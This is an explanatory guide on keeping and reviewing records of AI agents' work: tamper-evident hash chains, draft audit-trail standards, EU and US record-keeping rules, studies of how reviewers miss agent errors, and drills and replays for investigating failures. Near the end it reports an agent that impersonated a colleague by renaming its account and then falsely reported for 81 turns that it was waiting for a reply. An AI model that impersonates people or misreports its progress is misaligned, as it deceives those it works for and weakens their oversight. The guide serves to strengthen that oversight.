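Suppose an employee later changes the amount in record 2 to 49,200, to make it look as if the calculator was right and the email tool garbled the figure. A checker would proceed like this:

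1. Recalculate the hash of record 1. It is 144, which matches the value stored in record 2.
2. Recalculate the hash of record 2. Now 49,200 + 1,440 = 50,640 = 50 × 997 + 790, so the hash is 790.
3. Compare it with the value stored in record 3, which is 513. They differ, so someone has changed record 2 or the hash in record 3.

The employee could hide the mismatch by also changing the 513 in record 3 to 790, and the chain would then pass the check. But the final hash, that of record 3, would change from 215 to 991, because 49,920 + 7,900 = 57,820 = 57 × 997 + 991. Anyone who had received the original final hash would notice.

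The operator therefore has to regularly send the latest hash to someone who can't edit the log, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. Without that copy, an employee can rewrite the whole chain or delete its last record without being detected.

The toy hash would be useless in practice because adding 997 to an amount leaves the hash unchanged. An employee could enter £50,917 in record 2 and still get 513. Nobody knows a practical way to find an altered record that keeps the same SHA-256 hash.

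### What the chain can't detect

If the agent's search also returned the newer 2.5% clause but the logging software failed to record it, the three records would still form a valid chain. Numbering the records wouldn't reveal the gap, because the software only numbers the events it logs. To find the gap, a reviewer needs a record from another source, such as the contract store's log of the documents it sent.

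A record can also be false from the start. If a bug in the logging software wrote "2.5%" when the agent had received "4%", the chain would still protect the wrong number. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that, when outputs are linked to sources, even an attested trace can contain a mistaken judgement that a document supports a claim.

Signatures help only if the party under investigation doesn't hold the signing key. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another proposed design, the platform that runs the log signs the records, so an agent can't forge its own history. But if the same company runs the agent and the log, its staff might still be able to forge it.

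### Two proposals for a common format

Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals submitted them, and neither is an adopted standard. Each draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Supporters of this work have asked for a session to discuss a charter for a working group, according to the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

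Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a record format for a single agent's session. Each record names the agent, the time, the type of action and the outcome. In the version of August 2026, this formula links the records:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is a set of rules for writing JSON data in exactly one way. Without it, two programs could write the same record with its fields in different orders and get different hashes. The checker recalculates every hash, as in the valve example, and checks that no record has an earlier time than the one before it.

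Another of Sharif's ideas, useful with any format, is to write a record before an important action as well as after it. For high-risk systems, the draft requires this whenever the agent changes something outside itself, moves money or delegates a task. If the harness crashes during a payment, the log will at least show that the agent had permission to make it.

The second is to have a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif also recommends keeping another, append-only copy of the log that someone other than the operator maintains. Software compares the two copies every hour or day. In the valve example, the software would find the employee's change in only one copy.

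According to Sharif, each signed record takes about 2 milliseconds, and an outside timestamp adds 50 to 200 milliseconds. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes to store them. The draft describes the test set-up only as "commodity hardware", and the storage estimate doesn't include the documents the agent read.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, published in May 2026 and revised in September, deals with a different problem, in which agents from several organisations work on one task. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, and the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and has no way to tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

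In one design, each party records its own actions and attaches a shared identifier, so that an auditor can put the records together. The parties can add attestation, which helps show that a record is authentic, or a transparency log, which shows that it existed at a certain time. A transparency log is an append-only list that returns a signed receipt for each entry. Because everyone who reads it sees the same list, an operator can't show one history to a regulator and another to a customer.

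Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what it did or if all the parties collude. The September version also lets each agent run its own record store, which requires more trust in that agent's operator. The field names are still placeholders, so a vendor can't yet meaningfully claim to comply with this design.

### Hashes or readable content

Sharif's format does not allow raw inputs and outputs in the audit records, which store their hashes instead. Operators that want the raw data for debugging must store it in a separate system, but the draft doesn't require them to keep it.

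A reviewer who opens the record of the burst-pipe decision may find a 64-character hash in place of the policy document. She can hash a copy of the 2026 policy and compare the hashes to confirm that the agent received exactly that file. If nobody kept a copy, she knows only that the agent received some document.

Hashes also protect privacy less than they seem to, because anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. If a record contains the hash of either "pay" or "refuse", two guesses are enough. One hash in Sharif's sample trail begins e3b0c44298fc1c14, which many programmers will recognise as the SHA-256 hash of empty input. It is presumably a placeholder, but it shows how easy it is to recognise a common value.

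The operator can prevent guessing by adding a long random value, called a salt, to the content before hashing it. The salt has to stay secret, so it should be stored with the content and not in the log. The operator should also check the free-text fields for personal data. Sharif's format allows written error messages and explanations for human overrides, and either could contain a customer's name.

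### Keeping the content readable and private

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encrypted store | The log contains hashes, and another system holds the content | If the operator loses a key, nobody can read the content |
| Redacted views | The display hides personal or confidential details | The hidden text may be the evidence |
| Access by role | A claims reviewer can open her own cases, while an engineer sees only timings and errors | Someone has to maintain the permissions and record who opened what |
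| Deletion schedule | Software deletes content after a fixed time | A late complaint may find only a hash |

Most operators will need all four, but they should start with the separate store, because it lets them delete content without breaking the chain. For the insurer, it could work like this:

1. The harness adds a random salt to the customer's message, hashes the result and puts the hash in the chain.
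2. It encrypts the message and the salt with a key used only for that item.
3. When the insurer has to delete the message, it destroys the key and the encrypted file. Any forgotten backup of the file is then unreadable.
4. It adds a new record to the end of the chain, showing who authorised the deletion and why.

The chain stays valid because the insurer changed none of the earlier records. Sharif instead replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone". The hash in the next record then no longer matches the record before it, so the tombstone includes the original record's hash, and the checker accepts the break.

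A dishonest employee could replace an embarrassing record with a tombstone marked as a privacy request, and the chain would still pass verification. The tombstone also keeps the old record's signature, which can't match the new content. Adding a deletion record to the end of the chain instead avoids both problems, though it can't show whether the stated reason is true.

Removing a name from a document changes its hash, so if one hash covers the whole document, a reviewer can't verify a redacted copy. If the harness hashes each paragraph separately, the reviewer can still verify the unredacted paragraphs. The display should show where it has hidden text.

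Wang and colleagues warn that selective disclosure can remove the material a checker needs. In the burst-pipe case, the insurer might hide the memo about reducing payouts because it is confidential, even though it may have determined the outcome of the claim. In a dispute, someone independent should therefore be able to see the full record. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting content so that only a named auditor can open it. They also point out that registering even a hash alone in a transparency log reveals that an interaction took place and when.

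### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine or medical device (Annex I).

None of these rules apply yet. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives the original start date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed it. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The logging rule will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that late technical standards had made compliance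 harder than expected.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log events relevant to risks and monitoring |
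| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Only one of these rules expressly requires logs to include input data. The rule, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, covers remote biometric identification systems, such as face search. Their logs must include the input data that led to a match, the times of use, the reference database and the people who verified the result. None of the four articles expressly requires anyone to save the content an agent read for any other high-risk system.

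A provider could still decide that it has to record which data its agent read. Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and a log that doesn't show which CV a recruitment agent read would be little help in finding out why it rejected a candidate. This argument relies on the purpose of the rule, though, and the standards may set a different requirement.

Sharif's draft is a poor guide to these duties. Its compliance checklist presents the biometric requirements as if they applied to every high-risk system, and it cites Article 12(4), which doesn't exist. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start date, although the Omnibus had changed it more than three weeks earlier. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published a copy of the Act with the Omnibus's amendments marked, which is a safer source for the wording.

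The phrase "under its control" matters to companies that buy an agent as a service. If the vendor holds all the logs, the deployer may have none to keep or to examine when a customer complains. The contract should give the deployer access to the logs or regular copies of them.

Many agents fall outside these rules. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not household claims, so the burst-pipe agent probably isn't high-risk. The list doesn't cover the valve-buying agent either. Operators of such agents have to base their record-keeping on other laws and on their own need to defend their decisions.

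### Data protection and financial records

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an operator to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. Saving every context in full "in case it's useful" is hard to defend under this rule, especially if the agent opened files about people who had nothing to do with the task.

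Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, but an operator can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to defend a legal claim. The insurer could therefore probably keep the message about the loft pipes while the customer disputes its decision, but not for ever.

The GDPR still covers a hash of personal data if someone can connect the hash to a person. Sharif tells operators to look for personal data "even in hashed form", but also recommends keeping a hash of the erased content in the tombstone. If the content is easy to guess, someone could recover it by hashing guesses until one matches. Computing the hash with a secret salt, and deleting the salt along with the content, greatly reduces that risk.

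Financial firms often have to keep more. Under Article 19 of the AI Act, providers that are financial institutions must keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. This is the 2024 wording, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers and dealers to keep sent and received business communications for at least three years. Those who keep them electronically must use either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or a system that can recreate the original and logs every change and deletion, including when it was made and, where applicable, who made it.

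A log that contains only hashes would fail this rule. An email that a broker's agent sends to a client about a trade would normally count as a business communication. It's less clear whether the rule covers everything the agent read before writing the email, so a firm that wants to show why the agent sent it may have to keep more than the rule requires.

### How long to keep the records

Six months is often too short a time to keep logs. In England and Wales, people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract, so a customer could challenge the insurer's refusal long after the insurer had deleted the log. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems, to allow time for audits and investigations, but that would also be too short in this case.

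Different parts of a trace can have different deadlines. The insurer's schedule might look like this, although the periods are only examples and a lawyer would have to confirm them:

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content the agent received before deciding a claim | Six years after the decision | The customer may sue |
| Content from runs that led to no decision | 90 days | Engineers may need it to fix bugs |
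| Passwords and access keys | Never stored | No reviewer needs them |
| Hash chain and deletion records | As long as the oldest content they protect | Reviewers need them to check that content |

The first row covers everything that entered the context, including documents the agent didn't cite. If the insurer kept only the cited clause, it would delete the payout memo after a few months and could then no longer rerun the decision with and without the memo.

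The model provider may also hold a copy of the text. Its terms can change and can differ between products and settings, so the operator should read the current terms for the service it uses and save a dated copy. The operator needs to know how long the provider keeps ordinary requests, whether it keeps requests flagged for abuse longer, and whether any feature stores whole conversations. A court can override the provider's normal deletion schedule. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

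When a customer complains, the insurer's staff should also be able to suspend its own deletion schedule by marking the case, so that the software keeps everything connected with it. For the burst pipe, the software has to find those records by following the source identifiers from the refusal back to the March context, the memory note and the January chat. If the hold covered only the claim file, the software would still delete the chat, which is the only record that the customer had said "I think".

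## Reviewing the records: what people catch and miss

An insurer can keep perfect records for six years and still miss a mistake, because someone has to read the records and notice it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people spot agents' mistakes this way. The studies so far are small, and many participants work for large technology companies.

### Errors people missed in an ordinary trace

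*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows people its plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, so they had to leave each run and come back to it. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors.

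| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

A wrong result here means that the agent made an error that the person didn't fix, whether or not they noticed it. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

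In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed a log that listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. To know whether an action worked, a reviewer therefore has to check its result, such as the cart itself.

Four participants concentrated on the final answer, and another four looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. That approach can't catch an error that produces a believable number. One participant noticed that the agent had left the aquarium's official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

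### Three shorter displays

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was wordy, repetitive or hard to make sense of, so in the second study the researchers tried three summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to marked-up screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could still open the full trace. They judged whether each answer was correct, or could say they had too little information to tell.

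| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8 min 45 s |

The study collected little data. The paper gives only percentages, but they work out to a difference of six judgements between the best display and the worst. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the specification tasks may have been easier. For some tasks the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a right answer, a rule they added after the study had started. Eight of the 12 participants already knew Magentic-UI from the first study. The order of the three displays is plausible, but the size of the gaps between them is unreliable.

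According to their comments, six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show that the agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order without showing that it misread one. Four participants trusted a wrong answer partly because the display included evidence for it. Others opened only some of the screenshots, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

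The specification display also showed what the agent had looked for and not found. One participant ranked it first for that reason and felt that the other two displays made the agent seem confident without grounds. But the specification display's checklist format separates facts from the sequence of events, and people went back to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for citations. On average, participants ranked the full trace first for helping them check an answer, although they liked using it least.

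### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new people and combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that the requirement's status remained unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a mark took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

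Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers people caught, but its averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 with either display. The whole gain came from people accepting two more correct answers than they did with the ordinary trace.

When people caught an error, the new display cut their average time from 271 seconds to 230. Across all answers, it saved about 12 seconds. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance.

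When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7) than without it (3.6). The 95% confidence interval for this difference only just excludes zero. If the effect is real, it matters to operators because a confident reviewer is less likely to look again or ask a colleague.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had placed the ticks by hand, following the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a tick, which looked like the result of a check.

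People also tended to check whatever was easiest. Nine participants checked things like arithmetic, where an error is obvious, and people often missed mistakes elsewhere in the same task. In the valve purchase, the multiplication is the easiest thing to check, and it is correct.

All three studies used one agent and people already experienced with such tools. The second and third also used questions with a right answer, while real tasks often depend on what the user would accept. In the third study, many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

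### Less trust, same edits

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finer links between claims and sources help, in a study with 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA. The tool splits a model's answer and the source papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims match the papers and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out. The comparison display let people click on a sentence to see the source passage, as many commercial tools do.

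Each participant used both displays to edit drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism.

Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail (3.68 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.22, p = 0.015). But they kept about as much of its text. The researchers measured this as follows:

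reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the longer version)

A word edit is an addition, deletion or replacement, and the count excludes common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. The average score was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.313).

This measure doesn't show how many errors people caught. Someone who checks every claim in a sound draft and changes nothing scores 1, and so does someone who never reads it. A reviewer who changed "4%" to "2.5%" in a 200-word offer would score 0.995, even though that edit is worth £720. The study shows that lower trust didn't lead to more rewriting, but it doesn't show that people failed to review the drafts.

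Time pressure probably contributed. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, the software was slow, and more than half the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they had relied on the AI more because of it. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the comparison display (4.48 compared with 5.05). The papers were unfamiliar to them, since the researchers had excluded anyone who knew the papers well.

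The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 participants because they had rushed through without using the displays, entered gibberish, or been unable to engage with the information because of the delays. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of a display, but an operator's staff will include people who rush, so the remaining 26 may be more careful than a typical group of reviewers.

### Shortcuts in everyday review

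Laboratory studies can't show how people review agents in their own jobs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked for Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks and reviewed the result afterwards, using four shortcuts.

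Five of them treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This is risky, since the coding agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample abandoned about a quarter of their planned steps.

Many developers relied on passing tests. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee good enough tests. Several others pointed out that this approach depends on the quality of the tests. It also depends on the agent having run them, which the log can confirm.

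Others skimmed summaries, file lists or function names. For large changes, one person asked the agent to diagram how data moved through the code. Such a diagram can make the structure easier to follow, but it may be wrong because it also comes from the agent.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement adds little assurance if both answers come from the same mistaken source, as with the two insurance agents that had read the same note.

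Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work. Agents write a lot of code, and after each correction developers have to review everything again in case the agent changed something else. Some developers were much stricter with code that had to fit into a large existing system, and one read and approved every line of it. But the study relies on what developers said in interviews, so it doesn't measure how many errors each shortcut lets through.

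The preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar habit. Participants often decided whether to check further by seeing whether the result appeared to work, and a visible failure could make them start checking actively again. The valve offer would never have prompted that, because the email went out normally and contained a sensible price.

### Noticing a problem during the run

A reviewer who reads the trace a week later can't stop an email the agent has already sent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists real-time monitoring and steering, along with auditing afterwards, as the main ways to oversee an agent.

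Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but the advantage of those strategies wasn't as large in helping people stop the problematic actions that did appear. Overall, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problem than whether they corrected it.

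Participants' comments suggested that people stepped in when they could tell their judgement was needed, so a stop button alone wasn't enough. In the valve purchase, an approval box showing only "Send this email?" hides the decision. A better one would show the £49,920, the 4% clause and its date, so that the buyer has a reason to question it.

### Finding the right place in a long trace

Reading a long trace in order is a slow way to find one mistake. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of agent failures, recommends grouping actions by goal and sub-goal instead of by time, and showing screenshots or short replays as evidence.

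For the valve purchase, the groups could be "find the price", "find the contract terms" and "calculate and send the offer". A reviewer who doubts the 4% can go straight to the second group and easily see that the agent never searched for a newer clause. That omission would be much harder to notice in a list ordered by time.

The display should still let the reviewer switch back to the original order, because a model that groups the actions can put one in the wrong place, where nobody will look for it. The original order can also be evidence. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study said that once they see an early error, they know not to rely on anything after it.

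Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the plan, the log and the final report together. The software would match planned steps to actions, so a reviewer could see which steps the agent skipped and which actions it took without planning them. It would also mark any claimed outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", that no action in the log verified.

Reviewers can also start with actions that are hard to undo. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 tool calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to check them all. But the operator has to write patterns for its own work, because a list made for programmers wouldn't include sending a price to a supplier.

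### A review procedure

The procedure below uses the features that seemed to help people and adds precautions against the errors they made. None of these studies tested the procedure as a whole. The examples come from the valve purchase.

1. **Write the requirements before reading the answer.** The offer needs the price of the right product, the clause in force on that day, correct arithmetic and the right recipient. A reviewer who starts with the agent's steps may accept them because they look reasonable.
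2. **List the assumptions and what the agent didn't find.** The agent assumed that the 4% clause still applied. If it searched for amendments and found none, the list should include that search, and if it never searched, the list should make that clear. Software can draft the list, but the reviewer should add to it, because a short list may only mean that the software missed something.
3. **Open the exact source for each requirement.** Mark the requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and don't copy the agent's own ticks. This works only if the display matches what the agent received.
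4. **Check the result of each important action where it took effect.** For an offer, that means the sent email, and for a purchase, the cart or the order.
5. **Record what the reviewer saw and decided.** The record should name the reviewer and include the time, the sources they opened, the result for each requirement and the reason for the decision.

The saved review of the valve offer might look like this:

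| Requirement | Source the reviewer opened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The price is for the right valves | Cell D14 and the headings of its row and column | Met |
| The 4% clause was in force | All versions of clause 7.2 in the contract store | Contradicted: a 2.5% clause had replaced it |
| The arithmetic is correct | The calculator's input and result | Met |
| The email went to the right supplier | The sent email and the supplier's record | Met |
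| **Decision** | | Correct the offer to £49,200 |

The software should log which sources the reviewer opened, because people's own impressions of how thoroughly they checked are unreliable. In the second Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants believed at some point that they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. The log can show that a reviewer never opened a page, though it can't prove that they read the pages they did open. If the manufacturer later finds a second mistake, it can use the log to see whether the evidence was on the reviewer's screen.

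The procedure takes time. People took more than two minutes longer per answer with the specification display, which most resembles the procedure, than with the other two displays. Most operators will have to save the full procedure for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and check only a sample of the rest.

### What a spot check can find

Suppose an agent writes a report with 200 statements, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 20 that software has picked at random. The check misses every error if all ten wrong statements are among the 180 that the software left out. The probability of that is:

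180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34

The sample therefore contains at least one wrong statement about 66% of the time, but the reviewer also has to recognise that the statement is wrong. For illustration, we assume they recognise 52% of the wrong statements they see. This figure comes from the citation display in the second Magentic-UI study, where it described whole answers and was based on 23 judgements, so it isn't an estimate for any real reviewer.

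Each wrong statement in the sample then has a 48% chance of getting past the reviewer. The sample contains no wrong statements with probability 0.340, one with probability 0.397, two with probability 0.198 and three with probability 0.055. If the reviewer's misses are independent of each other, the probability that they recognise none is:

0.340 + 0.397 × 0.48 + 0.198 × 0.48² + 0.055 × 0.48³ + … ≈ 0.58

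The chance of recognising at least one error is therefore about 42%. The other two displays' figures give these results:

| Share of wrong statements the reviewer recognises | Chance of recognising at least one in a sample of 20 |
|---|---|
| 39% | 33% |
| 52% | 42% |
| 65% | 49% |
| 100% | 66% |

At the 52% recognition rate, a spot check finds no errors 58% of the time, even though one statement in 20 is wrong. An operator who takes a clean check to mean the report is correct will often be mistaken. The reviewer would have to check about 100 of the 200 statements to have a 95% chance of recognising at least one error. Even if they checked all 200, they would recognise only about five of the ten errors on average, so a larger sample can't make up for a display that makes errors hard to see.

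Reviewers also raise false alarms. With the citation display, people failed to accept two of the 12 correct answers. At that rate, a reviewer would raise about three false alarms in a sample with 19 correct statements, while recognising only about half an error on average. Someone should confirm each alarm before anyone changes the report.

Choosing the sample more carefully can help far more than enlarging it. Suppose software could pick out 40 statements that included eight of the ten errors, for instance by selecting statements that have no exact source or whose source has a newer version. If the reviewer checked 20 of those 40, the chance of recognising at least one error would rise from 42% to about 92%. Real software may select much less accurately, and checking only this group would always miss the two errors outside it. The operator should therefore still draw part of each sample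 at random from all the statements, which also shows whether the selection has stopped working.

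## Testing the records and investigating a failure

A review depends on being able to trace a statement back to its source. An operator can test this before the agent does any real work by planting known facts in test documents and asking someone to trace them.

### A tracing drill

In this invented drill, the valve manufacturer copies its price sheets, contracts and emails into a test system. A tester adds 60 made-up facts, such as a pressure rating of 16.37 bar for a valve that doesn't exist. The model can't have learned that value in training, and no other document contains it, so the tester knows where the agent got it. The agent then does ordinary purchasing tasks that need these facts.

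An internal auditor who didn't help build the agent receives its outputs and the same access an investigator would have after a real failure, but not the tester's list. The auditor has to trace each fact to the exact place it came from. Some facts should reach the outputs in ways that tend to lose the source, such as through a memory note, through a sub-agent, or from one of two contract versions that differ by a single number. The tester also adds a few facts with no source to the outputs, to see whether the auditor reports that they have none or attributes them to a plausible document.

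| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Planted facts with a saved copy in the trace ÷ planted facts the agent received | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Correct source | Facts traced to the right place and version ÷ facts with a saved copy | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Time taken | From opening the output to finding the source | Median 4 minutes, slowest 50 |

Together, the two percentages mean that the auditor could trace only 54 of the 60 facts, or 90%, though each percentage looks good on its own. The test system needs its own log of what it delivered, because the agent's trace alone doesn't show which records are missing. The longest time is also worth checking, since it often results from a missing link that the auditor had to work around.

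Suppose the three missing facts came through an unlogged sub-agent, and the three wrong answers all named the older of two contract versions. The manufacturer fixes both faults and repeats the drill with 60 new facts, and this time the auditor traces all of them.

### What 60 successes prove

If each fact has the same independent chance *p* of being untraceable, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At a failure rate of 5%, that is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, so a system that loses one source in 20 would still pass about one drill in 22. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean drill has a 5% chance:

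*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A perfect result is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%. A single failure would have raised this limit to about 7.7%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor would have to trace 299 facts without a failure.

The limit is much higher if the facts aren't independent. If the tester plants ten facts in each of six runs, and a logging fault affects a whole run at once, the drill amounts to six independent tests. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. It's better to spread the facts over many runs.

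A vendor's benchmark score can't replace the drill. Wang and colleagues' survey catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, its outside effects and any repair. For example, the retrieval tests label evidence but don't release tool calls or memory, and the memory tests don't check where an entry came from. A suitable benchmark may still exist, because the catalogue isn't exhaustive and nobody outside the team checked how it classified the entries.

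The survey also found no agreed definition of trace completeness. Wang and colleagues suggest running a reference harness that records everything and scoring other systems against it. The drill is a simpler version of this, but its percentages apply only to one company's documents, so they can't be used to compare vendors.

Another of their proposed measures uses real traces and needs no planted facts. Software can count the items that an agent used after someone had replaced them. It would find one such violation in the valve purchase if the record includes the date of the new clause.

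### From the harmful action to the first wrong step

After a real failure, nobody has a list of right answers. The investigator starts by identifying the harmful email, its time and recipient, the tool call that sent it, and the incorrect amount, which was £49,920 instead of £49,200. She also suspends scheduled deletion of everything connected with the run.

Then she confirms that the agent produced the action. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied failed runs from two public collections and found a fault they hadn't been looking for. In 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Earlier human labellers had blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs,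 most often the one that browsed the web. The finding is reliable because it comes from a plain text search.

Next, the investigator works backward through the steps, comparing each one's input with its output. The calculator and the email tool both worked correctly, so the investigator still has to find out how the agent came to use the superseded clause.

The first wrong step depends on what the search returned. If it returned both versions of the clause and the agent chose the old one, the choice was the mistake. If it returned only the old one, the mistake was in the search, or was made by whoever filed the new clause where the search couldn't find it. These cases need different fixes, and you can only tell them apart if the search result was saved.

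An investigator can easily stop at a step that came after the failure's origin. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the origin in the 88 runs in their sample that already had a human label for the decisive mistake. In 37 of them, they traced it to an earlier step than the labelled one, by a median of three steps. Usually the agent's plan or notes already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step only acted on it. The median origin came 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible.

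In one of their examples, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An investigator who read only the end of that trace would probably blame the delay on a slow colleague.

### Testing influence by replay

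Tracing the records back shows that the old clause entered the context and that its number matches the offer. To find out whether the clause changed the offer, the investigator replays the run from the saved context, with and without the clause. The harness supplies the recorded tool results and blocks every real action because, as Wang, Wen and colleagues note, an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

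These are the invented results:

| Saved context | Replays | Offers of £49,920 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with the superseded clause | 20 | 18 |
| Superseded clause removed | 20 | 1 |

The wrong price appears in 90% of the replays with the clause and 5% of those without it, a difference of 85 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only 20 replays on each side, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58 to 93 points. But chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in ten million times. If the wrong price had appeared in 12 replays with the clause and 8 without it, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time.

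The investigator should also read the replay in which the agent gave the wrong price even without the clause. Perhaps the agent found the same 4% in last year's order confirmation, in which case removing the clause wouldn't completely fix the problem.

A third set of replays, with the 2.5% clause in place of the old one, would test the repair by showing how often the agent reaches £49,200. Just removing the old clause wouldn't test it, because without any percentage the agent might offer £48,000, which is also wrong.

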